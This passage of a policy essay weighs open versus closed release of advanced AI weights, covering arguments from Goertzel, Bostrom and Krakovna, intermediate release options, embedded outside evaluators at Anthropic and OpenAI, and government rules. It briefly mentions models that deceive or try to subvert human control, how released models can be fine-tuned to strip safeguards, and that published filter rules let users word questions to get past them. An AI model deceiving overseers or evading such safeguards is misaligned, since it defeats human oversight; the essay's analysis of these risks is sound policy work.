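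Today's leading open models are a poor test of Goertzel's claim. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable, and all come from Chinese companies that trained them in-house and then published the weights. A large, varied community can adapt these models but had little say in how the companies made them. Mozilla gives examples closer to what Goertzel had in mind. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These projects suggest that openness leads people to build things that large companies neglect. That is valuable, but it isn't evidence that openness would make an AGI safer.

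Goertzel also thought that the case for secrecy depended on how AGI would arrive. If one simple trick gave whoever knew it a dramatic advantage, a trustworthy group could reasonably argue for keeping it secret. If AGI came from years of work on many different components, a varied community would have more to contribute, and the secret would leak anyway. Present-day models combine features of both cases, since they take years of work but a single employee could copy the finished weights.

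### Many AIs as a restraint on each other

Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman when it began in 2015, gave a different reason for openness. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, he argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it, so that no person or small group could have "AI superpower". He seems to have meant both that many AIs could stop a bad one and that wide access would keep power from concentrating.

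Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, worked out in more detail how AIs might restrain each other. They expected knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly even if the first one stayed locked up. After that, only other systems could make an AGI keep to agreed rules, and those systems would have to run on computers it couldn't break into. Researchers have known most of the techniques for building such computers since the 1960s and 1970s, but few people use them, because the software industry has built products worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations. So publishing AI designs would not be enough to make this kind of restraint work without also replacing much of the world's software, preferably beforehand.

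Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would help much. If they are copies or slight variations of one design, they may all have the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories can share code they would otherwise have to develop separately. Suppose any one of ten AIs could stop a dangerous one, but each has a 20% chance of a flaw that would prevent it from helping. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million if the flaws are independent, but 20% if the ten are copies.

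Even ten flawless AIs could restrain each other without doing anything for people. Bostrom compares them to our own species, whose many competing members did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs might also interact in unexpected ways, as trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. A balance of power could also end as soon as one AI made a technological breakthrough.

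He did describe circumstances in which the argument might work. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition could seize control, and the AIs would compete to offer people good deals, as companies do. But he thought this might not last long without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Otherwise people could end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, hoping a powerful neighbour would protect them.

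There is currently less variety among open models than one might expect from their number. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that Chinese models made up around 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption in the months before its paper came out. A thousand products built on the same few models could all fail in the same way.

### Concentration of power

Wide access could still limit the power of a few companies or governments, even if AIs proved bad at restraining each other. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the open letter on open weights, but people without a commercial interest share the worry. Chatham House describes concentration of power as a fundamental risk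 of AI that only wider access and control can reduce.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) of the Human Rights Foundation gives the example of a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, he argues, the company can read her questions, her government can demand them, and a rogue employee or a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since closed services generally require a card from a trusted bank. An open model on her own computer avoids these problems, although Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the kind of assistant that activists need.

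Her government can download the same model, however, and has far more computers to run it on. This is the main difficulty with using openness to spread power. People with equal access to a model still have very unequal amounts of hardware, and Bostrom thought influence over the future would then follow existing wealth and power more closely. He didn't think this was obviously bad. Someone who wants existing governments and ordinary people to be in charge, in proportion to the power they already have, might prefer it to control by whichever laboratory made the crucial discovery.

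The Tony Blair Institute recommends openness to countries that can't afford to build leading models, but warns that it is not "a silver bullet". A country that adopts an open model may still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. Huawei, for example, has offered DeepSeek's models through its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in the region, so a customer who chooses the free model may end up relying on Huawei. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about the internet, whose open standards helped a few companies grow and then build closed services on top.

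Spreading power also has drawbacks. Bostrom worried that openness would make it harder for the world to establish a single body able to solve global problems. If some future technology made attack easy and defence very difficult, each additional independent holder would make a disaster more likely. Someone who fears tyranny more than disorder could reasonably accept that risk, but having more holders, or more democratic ones, doesn't remove it.

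Even closed developers accept much of the argument about power for weak enough models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE. The disagreement is over the strongest models, which would do the most to equalise power but could also do the most damage.

### Secrets that don't stay secret

A design that its developer never publishes may still get out. Goertzel and Pitt listed several ways an elite group could lose control of its design. Someone could subvert the group's leaders, outsiders could take the design by force, or a member could defect for money or power, or after a quarrel. Goertzel later added that large technology companies constantly lose employees to competitors and aren't very good at keeping secrets for long. He doubted that government laboratories would do much better,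 because of spies.

A secret can also spread after its owner uses it. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, some of the most advanced malicious software of its time. Once others understood how it worked, much less skilled attackers could reuse its methods. Comparing publication with perfect secrecy therefore makes secrecy look better than it is.

Hibbard argued in 2017 that publishing algorithms wouldn't help bad actors much. He quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who thought that data protected a company from its rivals better than algorithms did, and that a better algorithm kept a company ahead for only a year or so. This was a good reply to worries about published research, but it doesn't apply to published weights, which already contain what the model learned from the data.

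Imperfect secrecy can still be worth having. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of having its weights stolen, there is a 59% chance that nobody has stolen them after five years, whereas publishing the weights gives them to everyone on the first day. A thief may also keep the weights private, particularly if the thief works for a government that wants an advantage. Defenders can use the delay to prepare.

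Anyone who steals weights from a leading laboratory probably has the skill and money to use them, and has shown a willingness to break the law. Secrecy is therefore least effective against some of the most dangerous recipients, and a theft gives them a model that most of their victims don't have. This is another reason to give chosen defenders early access, but only a weak reason to publish the weights.

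Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* points out that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, so nobody can shut down open AI. This makes a general ban look futile, but the next release could still be harmful, since it may be able to do things that none of those models can.

### If friendly designs really are easy to spoil

Goertzel's argument would be weakest if the modification asymmetry were true. Openness might still produce a better AGI, but a malicious group could easily turn it to its own purposes, and the better design would give that group a more capable system. In the example with made-up figures, raising the malicious risk from 20% to 30% brings the total risk for the better open design to 37%, above the 30% for closed development. Goertzel could answer that an open community would build an AI whose values were too entangled with its abilities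 for anyone to remove. That would save his argument, but only because the asymmetry would be false for that design.

The hope that AIs will restrain each other is more plausible than it might seem, because a friendly design can be easier to spoil than to build even if few people spoil it. If a thousand people hold a friendly AI and ten of them corrupt their copies, 990 friendly ones remain. Those could be enough to defend computer networks, but they would do little good if a single corrupted copy could help someone release a deadly virus.

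Outside researchers would still find errors that developers had missed, but they would have to do so before the design spread. Much of the research on open models doesn't need the most capable ones. Most of the open models in the experiments on damage and repair had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and a developer could keep publishing models of that size while withholding a dangerous one. Whether the results hold for much larger systems is uncertain.

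If a friendly design were easier to spoil than to build, concentrated power would still be just as serious a worry, because a company can abuse a monopoly however fragile its design is. But that worry would have to be weighed against a greater danger from openness. The risk of leaks would also no longer support openness. If a thief could easily spoil a stolen design, the developer would have more reason to spend money on guards and secure computers, but no more reason to publish.

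Hibbard's argument about agents would become stronger if a small change were enough to make a friendly AI serve one person, because an executive or engineer inside the company could also make that change, and could reach the design more easily than any thief. The public would then have more reason to want somebody watching Dr. Good and his staff, but also more reason not to want a copy of the design in every household.

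## Choices between full release and secrecy

People can want outsiders to monitor AI developers without wanting the developers' designs released to everyone. In *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked a new mailing list to publicise the petition for transparent AI. Krakovna replied the same day that the petition should not have combined transparency with open-sourcing. She considered transparency about how AI works and what people use it for very important, but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if the code was buggy or lacked safeguards against bad actors. She quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying of the laboratory, "We are not obligated to share everything".

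### Deciding each part separately

Five months later, Krakovna turned the objection into a proposal that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines for what to share and what to withhold. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness both looked really bad. She didn't want the companies to withhold all their code, because some published code probably helps safety. A total ban would also be impractical, since researchers share code to get recognition and to let others replicate their results. She admitted that outsiders would find it hard to verify how much a company was sharing.

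The argument against release depends on strangers getting something they can run and alter. It applies fully to weights and complete code, and partly to research papers, which save a rival some of the work. It hardly applies to a company's goals or its record of accidents, because neither would help anyone much in building a dangerous AI.

Krakovna's example is publishing a system's objective without the code for pursuing it. This doesn't work well for trained models, which have no separate objective to publish. The nearest substitute is a document describing how a company wants its model to behave, which several companies now publish. Readers can judge from it whether the stated aims are fair, but not whether the model has them.

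There are several options between full release and secrecy, and they weaken different premises of the argument.

| Option | Premise it weakens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods but not capabilities | Skipping safety work saves time | Some methods help with both |
| Release a model after better ones have existed for months | Nobody else can contain the result | Some dangers have no quick defence |
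| Release only below a capability limit | One bad recipient is enough for a catastrophe | Later tools can make the model more capable |
| Give researchers supervised access | A release reaches everyone and nobody can recall it | The developer chooses the researchers |
| Put outside inspectors in the company | Skipping safety work saves time, if inspectors can expose it | The company controls the evidence |

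None of these options makes a model harder to spoil.

### Publishing safety methods

In Bostrom's example, a team needs six months to make its system safe but has a lead of only two months. If another laboratory had published a method that cut the work to one month, the team could finish while still ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he founded Anthropic partly in the hope that other companies would adopt safety techniques once someone published them. He also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

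Some safety methods also make models more capable. Safety researchers helped develop training on human preferences to give AI goals that are hard to write down. The method also made language models useful enough to sell. This is similar to the old worry about publishing a way to make an AI pursue any goal before anyone knows which goal to give it.

Publishing other methods could show people what to remove from a model. Vetter and colleagues found internal features that someone repairing a model can weaken to improve its conduct, and that an attacker can strengthen. This helps the attacker fairly little, since they could already fine-tune the model on bad examples. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss are a harder case because the test procedure also shows how to misuse the model. OpenAI published the method and the scores but did not release the altered models.

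A safety method is fairly safe to publish if it still works against someone who has read about it. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data meets this standard well, because an attacker who learns that the knowledge is missing still has to find the text and train the model on it. Publishing the exact rules of a filter that blocks harmful questions is riskier, because readers can word their questions to get past it.

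Hedlin wants the United States to develop better safeguards for open models and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The comparison works for methods that remove dangerous abilities, but less well for methods of steering a model, which a rival could use to build a better product or a more controllable weapon.

### Waiting until better models exist

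A developer can hold a model back until stronger ones have been in use for some months. Defenders would then already have better tools than the ones attackers gain from the release, which weakens the premise that nobody could contain the result. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 were short versions of this approach.

Closed developers might give up little safety today by releasing a model's weights after a longer delay. American companies keep even their trailing models closed, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in general ability after about four months, so if a company released its weights a year after launch, the public would already have had a free model of similar ability for about eight months.

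That calculation depends on other developers continuing to release sooner. If every developer waited a year, defenders would have much more time to fix flaws. In the earlier example, where they fix a fifth of the remaining software flaws each month, about 410 of 1,000 flaws would be left after four months and about 70 after twelve.

Delaying release would help much less against a virus. It also wouldn't limit how dangerous a released model could be, since even the most capable models would eventually come out. In a fast takeoff, the result would depend almost entirely on the first system. If that system was friendly and much more capable, it could probably stop a spoiled copy of an older design, but if it was unfriendly, delaying the older design's release would make no difference.

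### Amodei, Huang and a capability limit

A capability limit is meant to keep the worst harm anyone can do with a released model bearable, on the assumption that somebody will misuse it. Amodei supports a version of this. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using the models would protect AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

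He proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He said that whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", though he expected biology to favour attackers strongly.

Amodei's greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the weights were open, and wrote that the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret. He therefore gave higher priority to keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation.

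Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants open models at the highest level of capability. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," including Chinese ones, he told Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Three days later, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". He also claimed in the post that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*.

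Neither Huang nor Amodei wants a ban. The letter Huang shared opposes "premature restrictions", while Amodei wants evidence that a strong model is safe before it is released. Amodei has the better argument about timing, because a developer can't recall weights after releasing them. But someone has to decide which models are capable enough to require this evidence. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, fear rules that would entrench the largest companies. A low capability threshold could do that even if it applied equally to everyone.

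A limit is also hard to apply because people can improve a model after it has been tested. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code and act on its own. Other people can build a better harness for an old model. A cautious developer would therefore need to leave a margin. If it expected later tools to add as much ability as six months of progress, it would have to stop releasing weights about six months before its models reached the limit.

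### Supervised access for researchers

A developer can let researchers study a model without giving them a copy, and can then withdraw access from anyone who misuses it, which it can't do after a release. Giving researchers the weights is much riskier. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before launch. Their tests of GPT-5 included deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. But the developer decides who gets this access. Foerster says some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, while academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics are the most likely to find out what a criminal could do with the model, and many of them can use open models instead.

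Tests of a nearly finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. Some risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model.

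### Inspectors inside companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic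 did have that power under the earlier terms, which applied when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It could have blocked the whole review, although it made no redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs.

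| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Chooses its own priorities within that run |
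| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar conduct | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices but have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

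Anthropic soon used its redaction clause to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted material. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to check.

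If Anthropic is right about that evidence, Krakovna's division between strategic and technical information does not always hold. The public needs to know how fast AI is speeding up its own development, but the details may tell a competitor how to do the same. Inspectors are a reasonable compromise here, but the public has to trust them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR can't rely on the law if the company it is checking stops cooperating.

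Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that it is too early to rely on a few inspectors' judgment, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books because they agree on what the figures mean. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop similar standards for AI. This is a strong reason for fewer redactions, though the evidence they need seldom includes a complete set of weights.

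Secrets could also leak from the inspectors. METR (2026) reported two security incidents earlier in the year: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Inspectors who work on the company's own equipment reduce this risk because they need to take less away with them.

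### What governments have chosen

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relaxes some of its rules for openly released models. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

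The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than 1/400 of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. So the Act places few demands on small research models. But training computation is only a rough guide to danger, and distillation can produce a strong model with much less computation.

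The US government has both supported open models and considered acting against them. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* let developers decide whether to release their models and promised a supportive environment for open ones. A year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the same administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy was promoting American open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. Hedlin wants the government to go much further and commit tens of billions of dollars to pay developers for open models that meet safety and performance criteria.

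Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Auditors can find a danger before a developer publishes a model's weights, but they can't supervise the copies afterwards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That would be the government's last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model, whereas the operator of a closed model could still withdraw it after release.

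Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's policy matters a great deal. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

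The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that it didn't consider the risk from models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention and investment, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches its internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. Z.ai and Moonshot have released stronger models since he wrote.

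Amodei's proposed tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.
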